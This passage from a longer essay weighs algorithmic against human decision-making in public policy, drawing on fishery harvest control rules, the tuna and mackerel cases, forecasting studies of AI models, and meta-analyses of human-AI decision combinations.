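Refusing new algorithms would leave decisions with officials using existing models, and both can also be opaque and biased. Governments rely on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate to compare ways of cutting emissions. Stoddard and colleagues report criticism that the models' seemingly objective method hides value judgements. Modellers have favoured large technological fixes, including growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them, which nobody had done at commercial scale when the review appeared. They have given less attention to using less energy or changing how economies work. If the public never hears about those options, its choices have been narrowed without any machine learning.

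Officials aren't necessarily more transparent than algorithms. Much of what is known about the Panama cases came from an environmental group's freedom of information requests, and the status of the criminal proceedings is still secret. The head of the fisheries regulator, which was fining fishers, reportedly said of the fishing sector, "we are on their side".

Sceptics can answer that people had ways to challenge these officials. Fishers appealed, and a lawyer could name the laws she thought the regulator had broken. Sceptics could also demand that governments open up the older models instead of adding new ones that are harder to understand. But information was missing in some cases, such as northern cod and the first weeks of an epidemic, when nobody knows how far the disease has spread. The claim that a lack of intelligence isn't the problem fits climate change much better than it fits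 these cases.

Sceptics should change their minds if better algorithms produced lasting restraint in a dispute where everyone had long known what to do and nothing else had shifted the balance of power. The Cordillera de Coiba case doesn't meet that test, because a determined minister and pressure from Europe came along with the satellite images. Machen and Pearce's predictions would be easier to check. Researchers could compare similar climate plans made with and without AI, and record how many different options reached the public debate, who took part, and whether people who lost out could find someone accountable for the decision. If the plans made with AI did as well on all of these measures, the predictions would be wrong.

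## The case for rules that people adopt in advance

Four governments had good scientific advice and still set the 2026 mackerel limit far above it. A machine with the authority to set the limit would have left people no routine way to correct its mistakes. Supporters of pre-agreed rules want people to keep control of the goal and hand only the yearly decision to a formula, as the blue whiting parties do for the total catch. One argument for agreeing in advance to follow a formula comes from economics, and it applies even when ministers are far-sighted and well informed.

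### A minister who relents

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can fall short of its own goals by making the best available decision every time. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want houses built. Once houses are there, dams are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People expect this, so they build the houses. A law against building there would have prevented the problem.

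Catch limits can work the same way. Suppose a minister warns that he will cut the limit sharply if the stock falls. Fishers then decide whether to buy more boats, which will pay for themselves only if the limit stays high. A year later the stock does fall. If the fleet is still small, the cut costs €10 million in lost income and saves €30 million worth of future fish, so he makes it. If fishers have borrowed heavily to buy boats, the cut bankrupts many of them and costs €50 million, so he leaves the limit high and the country loses the fish. Fishers who expect their neighbours to buy boats can predict this, so they buy boats too. The country loses €30 million, whereas the cut would have cost only €10 million if everyone had believed the minister would make it.

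This minister gives future fish their full weight, so he isn't short-sighted. But by the time he decides, people have already bought their boats, and he no longer has a reason to consider how the prospect of leniency led them to do so. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. It doesn't require a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

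The minister therefore gains by giving up his freedom to relent. If the law requires him to make the cut, and fishers believe that the law will hold, nobody buys the extra boats. But if fishers doubt the law and buy the boats anyway, it forces him into a €50 million loss when relenting would have cost €30 million.

A cleverer decision-maker would not solve this problem. Kydland and Prescott aimed their argument at economists who wanted to steer the economy with optimal control, a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment. A program that recalculated the best catch limit every year would treat the fleet's debt as a given, calculate that a higher limit was better, and raise it. The minister needs a commitment, which a page-long formula can provide as well as a neural network can.

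Commitment may also help against ordinary political pressure, which probably explains many weak limits better than time inconsistency does. In November 2026, the commission that manages menhaden, an oily fish, along the US Atlantic coast cut the next year's limit by 9%. According to its own scientific analysis, an even chance of meeting its ecosystem target required a 40% cut, as reported in Forage Fish Campaign's *Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission Ignores Mounting Scientific Evidence* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes industrial menhaden fishing. Whatever the commissioners' reasons, a binding formula would have left them less room to choose the smaller cut.

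### A formula with three numbers

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, give the standard form of a harvest control rule. Its input is *B*, the estimated size of the stock. Its output is the fishing rate, meaning the share of the stock that fleets may take that year. People choose two stock sizes, *X1* and *X2*, and a maximum rate, *Y2*:

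- If *B* is below *X1*, the rate is 0.
- If *B* is between *X1* and *X2*, the rate is *Y2* × (*B* − *X1*) ÷ (*X2* − *X1*), which rises in a straight line from 0 to *Y2*.
- If *B* is above *X2*, the rate stays at *Y2*.

Suppose that *X1* is 40,000 tonnes, *X2* is 80,000 tonnes and *Y2* is 0.2. At a stock of 60,000 tonnes, the rate is 0.2 × 20,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.1, so fleets may catch 6,000 tonnes. Other stock sizes give these results:

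| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Fishing rate | Permitted catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| 60,000 | 0.1 | 6,000 |
| 80,000 | 0.2 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 |

The catch falls much faster than the stock between *X1* and *X2*. When the stock shrinks by a quarter, from 80,000 to 60,000 tonnes, the catch drops by more than 60%. These steep cuts give the fish a chance to recover before the fishery has to close, but they are deepest when a minister would most like to relent.

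The sloping line is also useful politically. If a rule instead banned fishing below 60,000 tonnes and allowed the full rate above it, an estimate of 59,000 tonnes would give fishers nothing, while one of 61,000 would give them 12,200 tonnes. Doug Butterworth, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town who works on such rules, warns in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (2008) that jumps like this invite endless haggling over the estimate.

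Fisheries' rules differ in how they set the catch as a stock shrinks. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes the "40–10" rule used on the US Pacific coast, which allows no catch when a stock is below 10% of its unfished size and the full rate above 40%. South Africa's sardine industry wanted steady catches, so the fishery's 2008 rule capped the catch in good years, limited how fast it could fall, and guaranteed a minimum catch over a range of low stock sizes. Within that range, fleets took a larger share of the stock as it shrank, and the guarantee ended only at an emergency threshold. Governments have also used rules set in advance outside fisheries, in staged alert systems for epidemics and in the reserve that adjusts the supply of permits in the EU's carbon market.

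### Testing a rule before anyone has to obey it

To choose the numbers in the formula, fisheries scientists use management strategy evaluation, which tries out rules on simulated fish.

Scientists start by building many models of the fishery, each consistent with what they know. The models make different assumptions about uncertain things, such as how many young fish survive, how much catch goes unreported, or whether there is one stock or several. For northern cod, one model could have included an offshore fleet that kept making good catches while the stock shrank, so its catch figures made the stock look healthier than it was.

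They then run every candidate rule on every version. In each simulated year, the computer produces a survey with realistic errors, and the rule sets a catch from that survey alone. The simulated fleet takes its catch, the survivors breed, and the next year begins. Some mistakes therefore get corrected in later years. If an early survey overestimates the number of fish and the fleet takes too much, later surveys tend to show fewer fish and the catch comes down. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested rules for walleye, a freshwater fish, in 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

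Next, the scientists score the rules on the size of the catch, its stability and the risk to the stock. Suppose rule A allows an average catch of 14,000 tonnes a year, but the limit typically changes by 30% from year to year. Rule B allows an average of 12,000 tonnes, and the limit typically changes by 10%. Under both rules, the stock falls below 40,000 tonnes in 4% of the simulated years. Nobody can determine from the simulation whether steadier work for the crews is worth giving up 2,000 tonnes of fish a year.

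Managers have to choose among the candidate rules. For Pacific bluefin tuna, scientists gave them sixteen to compare, according to a report from the WCPFC, the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific. Butterworth says managers don't need precise objectives at the start, because they often learn what they want only when they see what they would give up under each option.

Finally, the managers adopt a management procedure, which fixes the data, the method of estimating the stock and the formula together. They also name the circumstances in which they may set it aside. *AMPLE*, a paper on software for teaching people about these procedures, explains that the managers then no longer need to negotiate the level of fishing every year.

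This kind of test gives rules an advantage over yearly advice. Butterworth (2005), in *Some Positives and Negatives of the OMP Approach*, argues that scientists can rarely calculate the risk of a single year's limit, because it depends on what managers do in later years. With a rule, scientists know what managers will do, provided the managers keep to it. Rules can also save time. South Africa's rock lobster working group needed 40 meetings to agree on a recommended catch in 1996, and only four the next year, when it had a rule.

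However, some of the haggling just moves to an earlier stage. The catches that a rule allows depend heavily on which simulated fisheries the scientists treat as most plausible. Butterworth reports that fishing companies and conservation groups argue hard over that choice, with companies focusing on the next few years and conservationists on the long term. But they have this argument only once every few years, before anyone knows exactly what the rule will require in a given season.

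### What a rule cannot do

A rule's reliability depends on the range of simulated fisheries used to test it. Scientists usually base that range on the stock's past behaviour, which may change. Butterworth says that South Africa's major fisheries left the tested range more often than the scientists had predicted. They could have tested a wider range, but a rule that keeps the stock safe in more unusual conditions has to allow smaller catches in normal ones. He preferred to accept more frequent exceptions to the rule, partly because fishing companies would otherwise have refused to agree to it.

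Simulations also compare only the rules that people think to include. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained a neural network to manage simulated walleye lakes for anglers who value only large fish. It scored about 30% better than the best of the simpler rules, because it also used the average weight of the fish and limited fishing while a large new generation grew. When the goal was total catch, it did no better than a well-tuned version of the three-number formula.

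Rules need a steady supply of the same data, and governments sometimes stop paying for it. The southern bluefin tuna commission had to develop a new procedure after an aerial survey ended in 2017, as Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh (2025) recount in *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*. Designers can prepare for shorter gaps by telling managers to reuse the previous year's figure. The International Whaling Commission's procedure lowers the catch limit the longer governments go without a survey, which gives whaling countries a reason to pay for one.

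No formula can bind a state that refuses to join an agreement or leaves it. The whaling commission pioneered this way of testing rules, but by 2008 it had never used its procedure because its ban on commercial whaling remained in force. Despite the simulations, talks on a new rule for Pacific bluefin ended without agreement in July 2026 after Mexico objected, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hội nghị quốc tế không đạt đồng thuận về tăng hạn ngạch*. States can also join a fisheries commission and opt out of particular limits. In the Indian Ocean, major tuna-fishing states that had long objected to the yellowfin limits became bound by them again only in May 2026, according to an industry statement in Baird Maritime's *Europeche* (2026).

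Governments can easily keep to a rule when it allows more fishing. Orain's *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments raised the Atlantic albacore limit from 47,251 to 50,000 tonnes, the most their management plan permits. The Basque government welcomed the decision as good for its fleet. This increase is weak evidence that the same governments would accept a deep cut.

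### When to set the rule aside

No test covers every situation, so a rule needs an exceptions clause. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) define exceptional circumstances as events or observations outside the range for which scientists tested the procedure. In the process they describe, scientists first ask whether such circumstances exist, then how serious they are, and then whether to change the catch limit the rule produced. Scientists can therefore find exceptional circumstances and still keep the limit.

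If the clause is too narrow, managers can't correct some errors promptly. Suppose new survey equipment overcounts the fish by a quarter, so that a stock of 48,000 tonnes looks like 60,000. The rule in the table would allow a catch of 6,000 tonnes, although it would allow only 1,920 for the true stock. If the clause covers a missing survey but not a misleading one, managers who discover the mistake must go on allowing about three times the right catch until the next review.

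If the exceptions clause is too wide, ministers regain their discretion. A minister who may suspend the rule whenever "economic conditions require it" will suspend it every year that it calls for a painful cut. Fishers will expect this and buy the boats anyway. Butterworth worries that any exceptions clause could let people resume the tinkering that the rule was meant to end, so he would require compelling evidence before anyone uses it.

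He also describes ways to reduce the need for improvised exceptions. Managers can correct the rule at scheduled reviews, which South Africa planned to hold every four years. They can also write emergency responses into the rule, though only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. For sardine and anchovy, whose numbers swing widely, South African scientists tested stricter formulas that take over when the stock falls below a threshold.

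Atlantic bluefin tuna shows how hard it is to write the clause on exceptions. In 2022 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a procedure that its scientists estimate has a 60% chance of keeping both the eastern and western stocks healthy over 30 years. Then a new method, which estimates the number of adults by finding close relatives in genetic samples, suggested that the western stock was larger than the scientists had thought. The agreed grounds for an exception included the stock being in a state "previously not considered plausible". The new estimates were within the range the scientists had tested, but changed which parts of that range looked likely. The scientists couldn't agree whether this was grounds for an exception, according to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* (2025). They gave governments two possible catch limits for the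 western stock, 2,568 tonnes from the adopted rule and 2,963 tonnes from a version retuned to the new evidence.

Governments chose neither option and set the limit at 3,081.6 tonnes. In their agreement, ICCAT (2025), they acknowledged that the adopted rule applies when nobody has confirmed an exception, and that it gives 2,568 tonnes. Their limit is 120% of that figure, the highest catch allowed under the exceptions protocol before an overshoot counts as an exceptional circumstance. They therefore used a margin meant for catches to set the limit itself. The stock may not suffer much, since the limit is only 4% above the retuned figure, but the commitment to the rule looks weaker. For the eastern stock, governments did accept the adopted rule's figure of 48,403 tonnes, which was higher than the retuned one.

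Butterworth had anticipated this behaviour twenty years earlier. He argued that if managers may go up to 10% above a rule's output, scientists should test the rule on the assumption that they always will. To keep the risk the same, a rule that would have allowed 20,000 tonnes must then allow only about 18,200. In any year when managers don't use the extra 10%, fleets catch less than they safely could.

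The western limit left no room for further overshoot. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would stop counting its anglers' catch towards its bluefin quota. Japan put the 2024 catch by these anglers at 451 tonnes. If they caught the same amount again and every country filled its quota, the total would be 38% above the rule's figure. Canada replied that the simulations had assumed a total including anglers' fish, so leaving them out would invalidate the tests. The European Union said that exceeding the limit would trigger the exceptions clause. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches of western Atlantic bluefin tuna* (2026), which collects the exchange, notes that neither the responsible panel's chair nor the secretariat had authority to decide whose reading was right.

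## Whether algorithms decide better on average

When governments set the western bluefin catch limit 20% above the figure given by the adopted rule, they chose their own judgement over a formula. Psychologists have spent more than seventy years studying how such choices usually turn out, though mostly in decisions about students and patients rather than fisheries.

### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, began the debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome from the same information, for example how professors would rate a graduate student, given the student's earlier test scores. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the book and later research and concluded that formulas beat expert intuition when the information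 and the outcome are both numbers. This finding would also apply to committees, because Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count discussion among experts as human judgement.

Algorithms have a modest advantage over people on average. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate. A government that wants a person in charge for other reasons could therefore often have one without losing much accuracy.

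The formulas can be simple. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, and statisticians normally pick the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes showed that formulas with much cruder weights, even equal ones, also beat experts. An official could rank fish stocks by risk in this way. She would score each stock, on the same scale, for how far its survey count had fallen, how far the average fish had shrunk and how much fishing had grown, then add the three scores. A stock with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would total 3 and rank as riskier than one with 1, 1 and 0.5, which would total 2.5.

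One of Dawes's rules predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one small dataset, the rule was right about all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*).

Some of the crude formulas imitated an expert. Researchers worked out how much weight the expert seemed to give each piece of information and applied those weights to every case. The formula predicted better than the expert, largely because people are inconsistent. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen measured this inconsistency in a 2007 experiment. Over three months, seven experienced software professionals estimated how long sixty tasks would take, and six of the tasks came up twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. A fisheries minister that inconsistent would allow too much fishing in some years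 and leave boats idle in others, even if the limits were right on average.

People still have to choose what goes into a formula. Dawes thought experts were much better at choosing the relevant information than at combining it. But experts can also choose badly, as the scientists who misjudged northern cod did.

### AI models against skilled forecasters

Researchers have tested language models separately, mainly by having them forecast events. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

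One test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. It also suspects AI systems of copying the betting-market prices supplied with some questions, since one older model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly. But copying would not explain why people did no better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including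 the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus contest with hundreds of entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth place that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).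 The same article reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

Choosing a policy requires forecasts of what would happen under each option. A minister setting a herring quota needs to know whether the stock would shrink next year under a limit of 50,000 tonnes and whether it would under 40,000. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they still trailed the best people. The decades-long forecasts that climate policy depends on are even harder to check, because good AI forecasters have existed for only a short time.

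The bots also have weaknesses that an average score can hide. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds them, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that they, like people, sometimes misapply probability and rely too much on their own reasoning.

### When a person has the last word

Even if an algorithm decides better than people, an official who can overrule it might improve the result or make it worse. Many experiments with people and AI have tested whether this power to overrule helps.

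*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The meta-analysis reports its 370 results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If people average 60 points on a test with a spread of 10, a *g* of +0.64 corresponds to an average of about 66.

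| What the combination is compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, creative tasks | +0.19 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, letting them overrule it usually worsened the results. The result for creative tasks, such as writing a text, came from few experiments and might be due to chance. Setting catch limits and ordering lockdowns are less like these tasks than like the decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options.

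In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

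Giving a person the final decision helps only if they correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overruling it when it was right. In the hotel task, people introduced four more errors in every hundred reviews than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more than they introduced.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its results by overruling it. Suppose a person wrongly overrules 5% of an AI's correct answers. If the AI is right in 60 cases out of 100, the person spoils 3 correct answers and needs to fix 8% of the 40 errors to improve the overall result. If the AI is right in 90 cases, the person spoils 4.5 and must fix almost half of the 10 errors.

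In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) found in seven medical case studies that a much stronger algorithm can discourage people from correcting it, which they call the "dominance trap". By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

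Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results, which came to 1,955 from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and results varied widely between experiments.

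These experiments support letting an AI decide, rather than only advise, on tasks where it is clearly better than people and only accuracy matters. But an official who chooses the arrangement beforehand may not know whether the AI or a person is better at the task. If she gives it to the weaker one, she could lose more than people usually lose by overriding an AI's advice.

Ministers who set catch limits have fishing boats to keep busy, and nobody in the bird-photograph experiment did, so the experiments may understate the harm done when ministers overrule good advice for political reasons. The experiments may also understate the good done by experienced scientists who have information the algorithm lacks. In Meehl's famous example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, as he does every week, but his colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The scientists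 who set aside the model's estimate of young blue whiting may have had similar information.

A pre-agreed rule with a narrow exceptions clause is meant to keep these corrections and prevent the rest. The experiments give some support for dividing the work this way. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled a separate part of the task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments on such arrangements, too few to show an effect. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

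### One stock and one atmosphere

An average is a good guide for someone who faces many similar cases, each of them small. If a formula is slightly more accurate than a hospital's doctors, the hospital will do better over thousands of patients by using it, even if the formula is wrong about some of them. An average is less useful to a country that has only one cod stock, or for decisions about the world's only atmosphere.

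Suppose a government can manage a fishery by one of two rules. Rule A yields 100 tonnes a year, but after each year's catch there is a 2% chance that the stock collapses permanently. Rule B yields 90 tonnes a year with no risk of collapse. The chance that fish remain under rule A shrinks by 2% a year, so the expected total catch under rule A over *n* years is 100 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ 0.02 tonnes.

| Years | Expected total, rule A (tonnes) | Total, rule B (tonnes) | Chance that A's stock has collapsed |
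|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 2% |
| 10 | 915 | 900 | 18% |
| 25 | 1,983 | 2,250 | 40% |
| 50 | 3,179 | 4,500 | 64% |

Rule A yields more fish than rule B in every year without a collapse, and its expected total stays higher for eleven years, which is longer than most ministers stay in office. Over 50 years, rule B is expected to yield about 40% more, if a tonne of fish in the last year counts as much as a tonne in the first.

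A ten-year trial would probably pick the wrong rule. The stock has an 82% chance of surviving ten years under rule A, and if it does, A would look 11% better than B. Researchers would have to watch the fishery for about 150 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one collapse. They could watch 150 fisheries for one year instead, but only if the fisheries were alike and collapsed independently of one another.

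People would not necessarily choose better. Ministers who judge a rule by its last ten catches would also pick A, while a program that accounted for the 2% risk and maximized the 50-year total would pick B. But we can't tell from a record of good years whether an algorithm has left out a rare disaster.

Slow feedback makes such an error harder to find. Companies that build AI forecasters can test a program on a great many past events, giving it only the information that existed before each one and adjusting it after each prediction. But developers of emissions rules have only one recent climate history to test them on, and a bad rule could run for decades before anyone had clear evidence against it.

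An algorithm's record also becomes less useful when conditions change, and a more capable model may not handle the change better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962. The models received case counts for the first 12 weeks of a season and had to give a range of likely figures for later weeks. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. They detected the rapid growth and raised their highest estimates, which then suited the worst outbreaks but were far too high for ordinary ones.

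The same error occurred with COVID-19 figures from 60 countries when the models were given only unlabelled numbers. It stopped when Merrill and colleagues added the country and starting date, so an official may be able to prevent it by explaining what the data are. Explaining the data didn't prevent the error for hyperinflation, even though the models could describe the crises when asked. One model wrote that Brazil's inflation in the 1980s might stabilise, and then gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

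Most forecasting tests would miss this problem because they ask yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether cases will pass 1,000, a model that gives a 30% chance gets the same score whether its highest estimate is 2,000 or 2 million, a difference that matters greatly to a health minister deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. The models' good results on ordinary forecasting questions are therefore weaker evidence about epidemics than they seem.

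The last difficulty is that one error can cause failures everywhere at once. Imagine that a hundred countries each manage a fishery by rule A. If the collapses are unrelated, about two fisheries fail in the first year, and there is practically no chance that all hundred fail within 50 years. But if all the countries use the same program, and the 2% is the yearly chance that a hidden fault in it wipes out every stock, the chance of losing all hundred within 50 years is 64%. The expected catch is the same in both cases, so an average would not reveal the danger. Ministers who decide inconsistently are less exposed to it because they tend to make different mistakes.

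People can share a mistake too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the progress of AI every year, perhaps because all their answers on the subject share a single error. A person with the final say is therefore a safeguard only if they can notice what the program has missed. A minister who sees only the program's output can't do this, but Canada's inshore fishers could, because they saw the size of the cod in their own nets.

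## What happened in fisheries

Governments have used a formula to set the catch of southern bluefin tuna since 2011, long enough to judge the formula by the state of the stock. For Northeast Atlantic mackerel, governments receive scientific advice every year and then negotiate the catch. The tuna have recovered and the mackerel have declined, but the formula explains less of this difference than it seems to.

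### Tuna by formula

Southern bluefin is a large, long-lived tuna that sells for high prices, especially in Japan. By about 2010, fishing had reduced the stock to roughly 5% of its unfished level. Scientists measure the stock by its capacity to reproduce, so a fish that breeds heavily counts for more than one that has just matured.

In 2011 the members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a management procedure, a harvest rule that scientists had tested in simulations of the stock. The current version gives a catch limit for each three-year period and can't change the limit by more than 3,000 tonnes at a time. It is designed to give a 50% chance that the stock will be above 30% of its unfished level by 2035.

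The procedure has three inputs. The first is the number of two-year-old fish. Scientists take a small tissue sample from young tuna, release them, and look for the same DNA in later catches. If they released 5,000 fish and then found one match in every 400 they tested, there would be about 2 million fish of that age. The second is how many tuna Japanese longliners catch for a given number of hooks. The third is an indicator of how many adults there are, which comes from searching genetic samples for parent-offspring pairs and half-siblings. These pairs turn up less often when there are more adults in the sea.

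CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* sets out the calculation for 2027 to 2029. The number of two-year-old fish averaged about 1.83 million, which did not change the limit because it was between 1 million and 2.6 million. The catch rate averaged 1.99 on the commission's scale. The limit starts to rise at about 1.42, so this input added 36.1%. The genetic estimate of adults added 0.8%. Together they would have raised the old limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes, but a cap reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit was 23,647 tonnes.

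Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the catch rate, which can stay high while a stock shrinks, as it did with northern cod. The commission's scientists recorded concerns about this input but still used it. Their concerns mattered much less because the cap held the increase to 3,000 tonnes, or 14.5%. The catch rate's contribution could have been 60% smaller and the limit would have been the same.

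The scientists found exceptional circumstances two years running. In 2025 the reason was that the tagging programme was changing and its future was uncertain. COVID-19 restrictions in Australia had also prevented the programme's 2020 count, and nobody had tested how missing data affect the procedure. In 2026 the reason was the longliners' unusually high catch rate for 2025. According to CCSBT, the scientists left the limit alone because the trend in catch rates was positive and they judged the risk to the stock low. That reasoning is slightly circular, because it relies on the trend in catch rates to justify accepting a suspicious catch rate. But that year's full stock assessment, which draws on more evidence, also showed improvement.

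Under the members' resolution, the procedure guides the limit from 2021 onwards, but they may also decide otherwise based on information it doesn't use. Butterworth wanted compelling evidence before anyone set a rule aside, which is a much stricter condition. The members have had little reason to use this clause, because the procedure has so far only raised the limit or left it unchanged. They accepted its exact figure for 2027 to 2029.

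The stock has grown under these limits. Scientists estimated it at 23% of its unfished level in 2023 and 28% in 2026. The 2026 figure could plausibly be from 21% to 37%, so the increase between 2023 and 2026 is less certain than the long-term increase from 5%. The fishing rate is about 55% of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch. CCSBT now expects to reach its target by 2028, seven years early. The reported catch in 2025 was 18,891 tonnes, 9% below the limit.

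It is hard to say how much credit the formula deserves. In 2009, two years before adopting it, the members had already cut the limit by about a fifth. They had also agreed on each member's percentage of the total, although they still argue about those shares. Japan and Australia together hold 71% of the quota, so two governments can do much to make an agreement last. And because the fish were recovering, the members never had to accept a painful result from the formula. The formula may have mattered most by slowing increases in the limit. Without a cap, catch rates like those of 2025 would have put the commission under pressure to allow much more fishing.

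### Mackerel by negotiation

The dispute over mackerel began when the fish appeared in large numbers off Iceland. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) puts Iceland's catch at 363 tonnes in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 159,263 in 2011. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes to 122,050 in two years. Norway and the United Kingdom didn't reduce their shares to accommodate Iceland and the Faroe Islands. Each government set its own quota, and since 2010 catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average.

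ICES based its mackerel advice on a harvest control rule in 2010, and from 2012 to 2015 it advised governments to follow a management plan. Both set the total catch by formula but did not settle who should catch less. In those five years, catches were between 34% and 73% above the top of the advised range.

The catch limit of 299,010 tonnes that the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom set for 2026 came from one of ICES's own formulas. ICES normally multiplies a target fishing rate of 0.191 by the size of the spawning stock divided by a trigger level of 4.12 million tonnes. With 2.74 million tonnes of spawning fish, the fishing rate comes to 0.127, which gives the 2026 limit.

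ICES switches to a stricter test when a stock falls below a lower limit, which for mackerel is 3.07 million tonnes. This is the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young in the past. The advice then becomes the catch that leaves an even chance of being above the limit a year after the fishing season begins. Scientists calculated what several catches would do:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Spawning stock forecast for 2027 (million tonnes) | Chance that it is below the lower limit |
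|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 39% |
| 174,357 (the advice) | 3.07 | 50% |
| 299,010 (the four states' total) | 2.96 | 57% |
| 435,390 | 2.85 | 65% |
| 755,143 (the estimated catch in 2025) | 2.59 | 79% |

The four governments therefore accepted a risk of 57% instead of 50%, and a forecast stock about 3% smaller, in return for roughly 125,000 tonnes of fish. According to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*, the Faroese side defended the total by saying it followed ICES's own principle. The decision is a weaker example of politicians ignoring science than the 71% gap suggests, because they chose the more lenient of two formulas. It could still be called reckless, since the stock was already below the limit.

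The greater danger was that fleets would catch more than 299,010 tonnes. In the agreed record published by the UK Government, the four states gave themselves 79.45% of that total, or about 237,600 tonnes. Russia, which was not a party to the deal, set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Together, these quotas exceed the total even before counting catches by the EU and Greenland. The four states had also agreed that each could exceed its quota by 10% and deduct the excess from its quota the next year.

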